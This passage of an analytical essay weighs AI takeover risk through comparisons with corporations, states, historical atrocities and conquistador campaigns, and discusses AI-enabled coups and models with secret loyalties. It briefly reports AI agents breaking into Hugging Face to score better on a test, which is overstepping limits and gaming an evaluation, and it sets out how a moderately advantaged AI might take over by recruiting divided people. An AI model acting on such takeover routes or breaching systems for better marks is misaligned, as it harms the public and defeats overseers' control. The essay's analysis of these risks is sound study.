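The routes in this debate aren't independent either. A secret takeover, a sudden breakdown and a war fought by machines all require AI systems that are both capable and misaligned. If the chance of that is 30%, the chance of at least one of these catastrophes can't exceed 30%, and adding variations with the same requirement doesn't raise that limit. A safer method is to estimate the probability of the shared conditions first, and then the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe if they hold.

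The same approach gives a rough idea of how much the argument over takeoff speed matters. If there is a 20% chance of a rapid jump, a 30% chance of catastrophe with a jump and a 10% chance without one, the total risk is 14%, and proving the jump impossible would lower it only to 10%. If the risk without a jump is 1% instead, the total is about 7%, and the same proof would lower it to 1%. Two people could agree completely about Binder's factories and the returns to AI research and still disagree about the danger, because only one of them takes Christiano's slow stories seriously.

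## Corporations and states as a test of the argument

Both fast and slow scenarios assume that very capable systems whose goals differ from people's will gain power at people's expense. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that corporations already seem to fit this description. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she sets out the usual argument for AI catastrophe and then repeats it with "corporation" in place of "AI system".

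### The argument with one word changed

In short, the new version goes like this:

1. Corporations pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. A large corporation can do far more than any one person.
3. Its goals only partly match human welfare, and nobody knows a reliable way to make them match.
4. Sufficiently capable agents with goals like that take control of the future and ruin it.
5. Corporations will therefore ruin the future.

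Hardly anyone believes the conclusion. Corporations cause real problems, but people keep those problems more or less under control, and many are glad that corporations exist. If the first three premises are true, the mistake must be in the fourth, which the argument about AI also depends on.

Grace expects people to answer that corporations are a special case, because their human staff can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or single-minded enough. She replies that the argument about AI should then mention these factors and show that AI differs on them. This is a reasonable demand, and she doesn't overstate what follows from it. She still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

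The record of corporations can't rule out a small risk of extinction. Britain first let anyone register a company for a fee in 1844. If companies had carried a 1% chance of destroying humanity every year since then, humanity would have had about a 16% chance of surviving to 2026, so a risk that large looks unlikely. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 83%, so survival is very weak evidence against a risk of that size.

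The first premise is vague because systems can pursue goals to very different degrees. An agent that always did whatever best served its goal would try to control nearly everything, since almost any resource might help. A thermostat also pursues a goal, in a sense, but doesn't try to gain that control. Grace thinks useful AI systems may fall somewhere in between. She imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, but never considers building nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its designers didn't give it that pattern of behaviour. Corporations may be fairly safe for the same reason. Some recent AI systems have been less restrained, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, mainly to get better marks on a test.

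### Hanson's tolerable superintelligences

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, uses the comparison to estimate how much people would lose by controlling AI imperfectly. In *AI risk again* (Hanson, 2023), he says large organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" compared with individuals. People control them imperfectly, so their leaders collect rents (gains at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers), but competition between organisations keeps these rents tolerable. AI might be harder to control because it would be faster, more competent and culturally more distant from people, but Hanson thinks people could live with rents two or four times as high.

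Suppose leaders now take 10% of what an organisation produces and AI managers would take 40%. Everyone else's share would fall from 90% to 60%, but they would be no worse off once output had grown by half. Hanson expects an economy dominated by AI to double every few months, so output would grow that much within a few months. He therefore accepts faster physical growth than most critics of the catastrophe scenarios do, but he doubts that a single small venture would become more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

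Hanson also denies that cleverer agents are necessarily harder to control. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that research on the agency problem, which arises whenever one person acts on another's behalf, doesn't find that smarter agents make it worse. But this research is about human agents, whose employers can dismiss them or take them to court. A smarter embezzler may steal far more and still not threaten the legal system. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* argues that competition and liability would restrain AI systems only if they stayed within the existing legal order.

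Hanson expects some AI ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks people as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the economy. Suppose there are a thousand equal ventures, each with a 1% chance of a coup every year. If the coups are independent, people lose about 1% of the economy in a typical year. If all the ventures run on copies of one model and turn against people together, there is a 1% chance of losing everything in the first year. The average loss that year is the same, but the chance of losing everything rises to about 50% within 70 years. Hanson's conclusion is sound if the coups are independent but badly wrong if the ventures all turn together, and the low cost of copying a model pushes AI companies towards the second case.

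### The danger already here

Two science fiction writers drew a darker lesson from the same comparison in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's story of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wondered why such a clever machine couldn't ask whether this was a good idea. He realised that corporations don't ask either, because the market doesn't reward the people who run them for doing so, though they are capable of it. He thought technologists who feared AI had created "a devil in their own image", and he was much more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

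Nine days later Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as making cars or selling beer, and all share the hidden goal of bringing in revenue, since a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies sometimes pursue revenue by changing their surroundings. Car makers, for example, depend on roads and fuel, and they lobby for laws that favour cars over buses and trams. Stross said it was misleading to look at the car industry alone, because oil companies, road builders and insurers work toward the same ends.

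Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that corporations and future AI systems would resemble each other, because both optimise for something other than the whole range of human values. For example, everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. But he objected to using the resemblance as evidence that fears of AI are absurd. He compared this to arguing that fusion power stations will never exist because stars are the real fusion power stations.

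Some of his readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and only used AI as an illustration. They are mostly right about Chiang's purpose, but Chiang also suggested that the fears don't reflect a real threat. Chiang's evidence for that concerns the character of the people who hold the fears, and a selfish billionaire can still be right about the threat.

Stross's point about automation matters more for Grace's argument. He observes that companies relied entirely on people for their internal operations for a century and a half, but are now automating quickly and keep each employee only until software can do the job more efficiently. If companies have been fairly safe because people run them from the inside, their past record is a poor guide to how safe companies with hardly any employees will be.

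### Many people and one fast mind

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, from Arbital, a website that collected explanations of ideas about AI risk, disputes the second premise. It argues that a corporation beats an individual only at work that many people can do side by side. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than send its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an online chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves.

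A standard formula from computing shows how severe this limit is. If a fraction s of a job has to be done in sequence and N workers share the rest, the time it takes, compared with one worker, is

s + (1 − s)/N

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence (s = 10%), a thousand workers finish 9.9 times as fast as one, and even a million can't reach 10 times. A single worker who thinks 50 times as fast finishes 50 times as fast, as long as nothing else causes delay. A thousand such workers finish about 500 times as fast. A company can buy only the larger workforce, while AI systems could have both advantages.

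In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction, between three kinds of superintelligence. The chapter guide *Superintelligence 5*, written for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, however long they take.

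According to AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. They can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably could not have discovered general relativity as Einstein did. Organisations are also often slower than the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company itself can contribute only through procedures it designed months or years earlier.

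Nobody can test the claim about Einstein, but there is now a comparable case with AI. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours. It isn't clear how much speed, numbers and quality of thought each contributed, but it is very hard to believe that 10,000 ordinary mathematicians could have done the same in four days.

None of this refutes Grace's point that most human power comes from what societies have learned and built over generations, and very little from any individual's intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be able to invent better weapons than a whole society. Whether AI systems could take over therefore depends on their power relative to the rest of the world, and outperforming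 the best human is little evidence that they could.

No corporation comes close to that standard. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million workers, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's workers. AI systems might come much closer. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in *AI 2027* correspond to 50,000 excellent programmers working at thirty times human speed, or about 1.5 million at normal speed if the work can easily be divided among them. That is as much labour as a large corporation has, all of it expert, and it could grow as fast as someone could supply chips to run more copies.

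### The people inside

Corporations are also made up of people with their own lives and consciences. Arbital gives the example of tobacco companies, which have behaved appallingly but whose staff would still object to being turned into paperclips. Self-interest also restrains employees. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison for only a small share of the gain.

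An organisation staffed by AI might lack this protection, even if each AI worker has been trained to behave ethically. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with an AI consultancy that proposed business solutions and an AI software team that built products. Across 12 tasks, the teams met business goals better than single agents but followed their standards of behaviour less well. Agents given a small part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

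This looks very much like the corporate behaviour Chiang complains about, but without any human employees. The experiment compares teams of AI agents with single agents, so it doesn't show whether the teams would behave worse than a human consultancy. It also concerns business ethics, which is very different from seizing power. But it counts against the idea that a group of well-behaved AI systems will automatically be a well-behaved organisation.

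### States

Another answer to Grace is that she chose the wrong institutions. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and a test of what powerful agents do should use the most powerful ones. Companies have a comparatively mild record partly because governments stop them from keeping nuclear weapons or private armies. Some companies that had armies, such as the East India Company, conquered territory.

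No higher authority restrains states in this way. They have built thousands of nuclear warheads and have come close to using them by mistake, as in Petrov's case in 1983. So the institutions that best fit Grace's description have created a serious risk of global catastrophe, although no state has destroyed humanity or ruled all of it. In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman treats states and corporations as artificial agents that people began building a few hundred years ago. In his view, they have made people richer, safer and healthier than earlier generations could have imagined.

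The philosopher Rory Svarc uses states to defend a more hopeful view. States often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy each other, and a state can want power and still care a little about people in other countries. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, answering Svarc in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, are sympathetic but point out that peace between states relies partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power.

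Suppose an attacker gains 100 if it wins and loses 300 if the victim retaliates. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the attacker has more than a 75% chance of avoiding retaliation. If the victim is so weak that the attacker would lose only 10, a chance above about 9% is enough. People could deter an AI that needed their power stations or feared their armies, but they might have nothing to threaten a superintelligence with. Cappelen and colleagues add that they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which states also pose a serious risk of extinction-level disasters.

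### Firms, states and AI compared

| | Large firm | Powerful state | Advanced AI | The difference mostly disappears if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | Human, slower in committee | Human, slower in committee | Potentially many times human | AI thinks at about human speed |
| Copying | Hires and trains people over months | Raises and educates people over decades | Copies a trained model in minutes, given chips | Chips are scarce |
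| Unity of purpose | Owners, managers and staff want different things | Parties, ministries and regions compete | Copies may share one goal, rival models need not | Many different models share the work |
| Dependence on human workers | Nearly total, but falling | Nearly total, including soldiers | Total for most physical work now, none once self-sufficient | Robots can't replace people |
| Outside checks | Courts, regulators, competitors, customers | Other states, and sometimes its own citizens | Like a firm's while people control it, perhaps none later | No AI is far ahead of the others |
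| Physical expansion | Limited by money and labour | Limited by taxes, labour and rivals | Might double in about a year with full automation | Automation stays partial |

The columns for firms and AI are growing more alike because AI companies are themselves firms. Anthropic's researchers are subject to the courts and face competitors, but AI now does a good deal of their work.

### The comparison and the three assumptions

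The analogy counts most heavily against a rapid jump in ability. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), a podcast with the political commentator Richard Hanania, Hanson says that firms are superintelligences of a sort and improve only slowly. Companies have always been able to use their profits to get better at making profits, but no company has overtaken the world this way. In the AI Impacts interview, he adds that innovation mostly consists of many small steps. Even the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from one generation to the next, and no single leap accounted for much of the total improvement.

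Arbital offers a good explanation of why firms improve slowly. A company can change its rules and replace its managers, but it can't redesign their brains, and attempts at improvement often end in more bureaucracy. Few companies have even adopted internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on outcomes such as whether a product will be late, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. By contrast, an AI system doing AI research works directly on what makes it intelligent. That makes the slow improvement of ordinary firms weak evidence about firms whose researchers are AI systems. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is more relevant, though that could be a one-off gain.

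History is less informative about physical expansion, because every company and state so far has needed people to run its machines. Their growth rates therefore can't refute calculations like Binder's, which assume no such need. But corporations show that an agent without a body can acquire factories, ships and a workforce by paying for them. Most of a multinational's employees have never met its directors, and many suppliers don't know what their parts are for. This makes it more believable that an AI could gain physical power through human labour long before a robot economy existed.

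Human institutions are a fair model of cooperation between rival AI systems, but a poor model of cooperation between copies of one system. Members of cartels cheat, and officers planning a coup can't be sure their colleagues will turn up. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which having many independent AI systems makes people safer. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of being well aligned. With one superintelligence, people have a 30% chance of keeping everything and a 70% chance of losing everything. With many that bargain peacefully, the 30% that are aligned secure about 30% of the world's resources, and people survive. Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight instead, that the misaligned ones might find it fairly easy to destroy humanity despite the aligned ones, or that making an AI safe might leave it weaker than its rivals.

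### If AI were slow, few or dependent on people

If an AI thought no faster than people, courts, regulators and competitors would have time to respond to it, as they do with companies. But it could still copy itself, and the copies might share a goal. A large company whose employees were identical, never tired and never leaked documents would be unusually dangerous even at human speed.

"Few" can mean that AI does little of the world's thinking or that there are few different models, and the two have opposite effects. If AI systems do only a small part of the thinking, they can't outmatch everyone else, and Grace describes a future in which their share grows over several decades while people gain experience of dealing with them. How long people have depends on the growth rate. If AI does 1% of the world's thinking and the amount it does doubles every year while people's stays the same, it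 reaches half in a little under seven years. If the amount grows tenfold a year, it takes about two. But if there are only a few models, each doing a large share of the work, people no longer have the competition that Hanson relies on.

How closely an AI resembles a corporation or state depends most on whether it needs people. An AI that needs miners, technicians and soldiers is in much the same position as a company or government, which people can weaken by refusing to work for it. The likeness is still imperfect, because employees usually know who employs them, and an AI could hide behind an ordinary company. A self-sufficient AI would have no workers to lose, which has never been true of any corporation or state.

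## What harms done by human institutions show

No corporation or state has destroyed humanity, but several have killed people by the million. The table covers five of the worst cases.

| Case | Estimated deaths | Time | Technology | Whose cooperation | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward famine, China | 16.5–45 million | About 3 years | Communal granaries and kitchens | Local officials and militias | Party leaders reversed the policy |
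| Congo Free State | 1.2–10 million | 23 years | Rifles, river steamers | African soldiers, armed sentries, chiefs | Foreign protest, Belgian annexation, exhausted rubber vines |
| Bengal famine under the East India Company | 1–10 million | About 1 year | Nothing new | Indian tax collectors and grain agents | Rain |
| Rwandan genocide | 500,000–1.07 million | About 100 days | Machine guns, clubs, sharpened bamboo | Soldiers, militias, several hundred thousand civilians | A rebel army's victory |
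| Tobacco | About 100 million in the 20th century | Over a century | Cigarette machines, advertising | Farmers, shopkeepers, smokers | Taxes, lawsuits, bans on advertising and smoking |

The ranges are wide because nobody counted most of the dead at the time. Demographers estimate a famine's toll by subtracting the deaths expected in normal years from the estimated total. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers a three-year toll by about two million. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, reports that specialists' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million. The historian Frank Dikötter's estimate of 45 million relies on a normal rate of 10 per thousand, which Ó Gráda finds implausibly low for a country where, less than a decade earlier, the rate had been about 25.

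Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, estimates that the Rwandan genocide killed 512,000 or 662,000 Tutsi, or 63–82% of all Tutsi. These figures come from subtracting 300,000 or 150,000 survivors from a population of about 812,000 before the genocide. The Rwandan government's count of 1.07 million dead is larger than that entire population estimate.

### Killing without new technology

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that rural China as a whole had almost three times the food it needed to avoid mass starvation, even after the state had taken its share. But planners set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from the more productive regions.

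Suppose each person needs 70 units of food to survive. A fertile region expects to grow 300 per person and owes the state 180, while a less fertile region expects 150 and owes 30, so both plan to keep 120. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the fertile region keeps only 60 and the less fertile one keeps 90. The average is 75, which is enough, but people in the fertile region starve. Meng and colleagues find that death rates followed this pattern, and they attribute 32–43% of the deaths to the quota system. Ó Gráda finds that the famine hit the poorest regions hardest. Income and grain production are different, but the two findings are somewhat hard to reconcile.

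The leaders in Beijing seem to have learned how bad the famine was only after millions had died. They relied on loosely supervised local officials, who had exaggerated their harvests. Mao was visibly shaken by reports from one district in October 1960, and his deputy Liu Shaoqi turned against the policy after visiting his home village in 1961. Ó Gráda calls this "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" and distinguishes it from deliberate starvation. It resembles the "whimper" scenario in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which an organisation works to improve a number while the thing the number was supposed to measure gets worse. Many of the deaths were also violent. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* notes that officials beat to death people they suspected of hoarding grain.

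King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo as a private possession, where success was measured in kilograms of rubber. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) describes how one company listed the men in each village and demanded four kilos from each man every fortnight. Armed sentries, often former slaves, flogged, jailed or shot those who fell behind. Each trading post kept about 80 men with rifles, and a steamer could bring state troops within days.

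Disease and hunger killed many more people as soldiers, porters and refugees moved around, so historians disagree about how many deaths to blame on the regime. Some estimate that half the population died, and others say the data are too poor for any estimate. The encyclopedia article *Atrocities in the Congo Free State* puts the fall in population at 1.2 to 10 million. In 1903 a new law limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, but the administration in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising, and the law changed little.

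The Bengal famine began with a drought, but the East India Company had controlled the province's taxes since 1765. In January 1770 the head of its council proposed cutting the land tax by about 7% in the worst districts. He withdrew the idea ten days later because people were still paying. The Company then raised the tax by 10%, which Famine Tales' *Chhiattor-er Monnontor* counts among the famine's infamous brutalities. Older histories put the dead at up to ten million, while the historian Rajat Datta estimates about 1.2 million. *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (Roy 2016) warns that purely political accounts of Indian famines overstate what the state could have done, because officials knew so little. But its argument about ignorance mainly concerns the nineteenth century.

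Rwanda was the fastest of the five. Rogall gives a toll of about 800,000 in roughly 100 days, and says that killing on this scale was possible only because so many civilians joined in. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* estimates from court records that 847,000 to 888,000 people took part, most of them only in looting and other property crimes. It estimates that about 230,000 were guilty of violence, slightly more than the 175,000 to 210,000 in Straus (2004), *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*. That works out to between two and four deaths per violent offender, but the number varied widely. Human Rights Watch points out that a soldier with a machine gun might kill hundreds, while elsewhere a group with clubs killed one person together.

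Tobacco killed more people than the other four put together, and selling it was legal. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the companies disputed the link for decades. The World Health Organization still attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco. Because smokers bought the product themselves and the harm took decades to appear, the industry never looked like an attacker.

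An organisation can therefore kill millions without any sudden jump in ability, and often without wanting anyone dead. This is evidence against critics' claim that a catastrophe needs exotic weapons. It is much weaker evidence that AI could do the same, because in every case the organisation already controlled land, food, soldiers or a market.

### Small forces and large empires

Some groups have gained that kind of control from a very small start. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes three in an essay for AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and two years later captured the capital of an empire of several million. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes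 against opponents who had more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. The Spanish and Portuguese also had practice at conquest, and they were good at finding allies and judging which promises they could break. He concludes that an AI wouldn't need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined or have "god-like" technology. A moderate advantage might be enough if the AI could turn people against each other.

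Historians would correct several parts of the story. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up about 1% of the army or less. Matthew Restall and other historians treat the war largely as one between native peoples, with the Spanish as one party. The city of Tlaxcala, for example, had its own reasons to destroy the Aztecs. The familiar version also comes largely from the Spaniards. In a student paper, *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner points out that they wrote their letters and memoirs to justify what they had done.

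The role of disease is more contentious. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital between Cortés's flight from it in 1520 and his capture of it in 1521. Kokotajlo argues that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and had no part in Afonso's victories. Even if it had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, an attacker outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have faced odds of 1,000 to one. But a society that loses most of its people also loses commanders, harvests and trust in its rulers, so its strength could fall far more than its population.

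The essay also makes the conquests look more complete and more reliable than they were. It describes Afonso's plan as finished by 1513, but he failed to take Aden that year, and Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading history books on the subject left his overall view unchanged.

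His main point still holds after these corrections, and the East India Company provides another example. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers, most of them Indian, beat an army of around 50,000 after their commander, Robert Clive, persuaded one of the opposing commanders to change sides. Thirteen years later the Company was collecting taxes during a famine. An outsider with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a divided society by recruiting part of it.

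All of these conquerors still depended on local soldiers, and they had the advantage of surprise. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because he had no experience of such people. Japan, by contrast, had seen what Western fleets did to China. When American warships arrived in 1853, it gave way on trade, rebuilt its army and kept its independence. People have been writing about AI takeover for decades, so governments are in a better position than the Incas were, provided they can recognise an attempt when it comes.

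### What kind of base rate this is

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. The five disasters can't be used to estimate one for AI, because they were chosen for being disasters. A fair estimate would also have to count the companies and governments that never kill a million people, which is most of them.

Human extinction has never happened, but, as with companies since 1844, a record of survival can't rule out a small yearly risk. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/n, which for two hundred years gives a limit of 1.5% a year. Counting a hundred states separately doesn't lower the total. It gives 20,000 trials and a yearly limit of 0.015% per state, but across a hundred states that adds up to 1.5% again. A yearly risk of 1.5% would mean a 14% chance of extinction over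 a decade, which is higher than the 10% that Evan Hubinger gave as a minimum for AI and that many critics find absurd. The 14% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the record behind it is biased, since nobody would be alive to record an extinction.

Choosing which past cases to compare AI with is harder than calculating a rate from them. If advanced AI is a new technology, it belongs with thousands of inventions that didn't end the world. If it is a new kind of institution, it belongs with a group that has killed millions of people but never caused human extinction. If it is more like a smarter species, the main precedent is the arrival of our own, after which every other kind of human disappeared. Each comparison has some merit, so a person's choice among them mostly reflects what they already believed about AI.

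These death tolls were limited because the killers wanted some people to survive. Rwandans who joined in expected to keep their own families and often to gain a neighbour's land. No one could have recruited 230,000 people for a plan that included killing them and their children. Leopold's agents needed people to collect the rubber. An AI that still needed workers would have a similar reason to stop short of killing everyone, but a self-sufficient AI wouldn't.

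Outsiders or superiors also stopped most of these disasters. A rebel army ended the genocide by routing the government's forces in July, according to ROAPE. Protest abroad pushed Belgium to take the Congo from its king, although Roes finds little evidence that this sharply changed life there, and in some districts the rubber had already run out. China's leaders reversed their own policy. A takeover that left no rival army, foreign public or higher authority would remove all of these checks.

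The need for human participants makes killing everyone very difficult, but it has often failed to protect a minority. In parts of Rwanda, violence began before the extremists had taken control of the government, according to LSE's description of research by the political scientist Omar McDoom. Some ordinary people took part without waiting for orders.

### Present harms or future ones

If people can do this much damage by themselves, it seems reasonable to worry first about what people are doing with AI now. Lennard (2026) makes this case in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development, just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for them because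 it draws attention away from known harms, including AI's use in war. She adds that these executives stand to profit from both the AI boom and spending on AI safety.

Her argument can hold even if the executives are sincere. Politicians have limited time, so hearings about extinction leave less of it for surveillance and polluted water. Victims of present harms can testify, and officials can check whether a remedy worked. But nobody can be sure which measures lower the risk of losing control of AI, and the experts who advise on that risk often work for the companies that create it. A society that can't hold AI companies accountable for visible harms is also unlikely to control them when the danger is hypothetical.

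Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a scholarly version of this argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They object to building general-purpose AI, which they say nobody can test properly because nobody has defined what it is for. They want researchers to build systems for particular tasks, with safety procedures suited to those tasks. This would do more to prevent a takeover than most of what AI companies propose, although Gebru and Torres dismiss talk of takeover.

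In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, that tested whether such warnings distract people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time, so they answer only part of Lennard's complaint. Her suspicion of the executives' timing also has a weakness, since a real slowdown would presumably mean fewer new data centers.

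Comparing expected deaths can't settle which risk should take priority either. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years equals about 82 million expected deaths, or eight million a year, about as many as tobacco kills. That would justify a great deal of effort if it worked. Governments know that taxes and advertising bans reduce smoking, which has fallen from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to roughly one in ten. But nobody has comparable evidence about which policies would halve a 1% risk of extinction.

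The best reply to Lennard is that present and future harms have many of the same causes. Companies in a hurry release systems that they don't fully understand and that outsiders can't inspect. Independent testing, compulsory accident reports and legal liability would help with both kinds of harm. A rule that a person must approve every military strike would protect civilians now and make it harder for an AI to turn weapons against people. But some measures help with only one kind of harm, so money and attention still have to be divided. For example, limits on wastewater from data centers address a present harm, while research into models that hide their goals won't help people who have lost their jobs.

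### Rulers who don't need citizens

The two sets of worries overlap most clearly in the possibility that a few people could use AI to seize a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this risk in a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and they include established democracies among the countries at risk.

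As Forethought points out, even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had the defence minister and the head of the KGB on their side, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work, though. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders led theirs. If AI soldiers and officials were trained to obey one person, that person wouldn't need to persuade anyone to take part in a coup.

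In an interview, Davidson and Wiblin (2025) discuss three ways people could use AI to seize power. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks. Forethought also warns of secret loyalties, where someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone.

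The longer-term danger, as in gradual disempowerment, is that rulers would stop needing the public. 80,000 Hours introduces the same interview with the argument that industrial countries became democratic partly because they needed educated citizens to stay competitive. The Congo shows, even more clearly than the Soviet Union did, that being needed doesn't by itself protect people. Leopold's state depended on the labour of nearly every village in the rubber districts, which it got by taking hostages and burning homes. Being needed protects people when they can withhold their work, leave, or vote. AI would directly weaken their power to withhold work, and a government with AI police could stop them from leaving or voting.

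A human coup could also open the way to an AI takeover. One reader of Forethought's report argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have people keep those systems in check during the coup. If the AI had aims of its own, it would then control an army without human supervision. Handing power back as instructed would be some evidence that the AI was obedient, but the plotters would still have taken power over everyone else.

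Forethought recommends that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, test their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. The tests would be useful whether a hidden goal came from a plotter or from a training accident. Buying from several suppliers would make it less likely that all of an army's AI systems would fail or rebel at once. Sharing the most capable systems is a harder choice, because it weakens any one group's monopoly but gives more people the means to attempt a coup or build a weapon.
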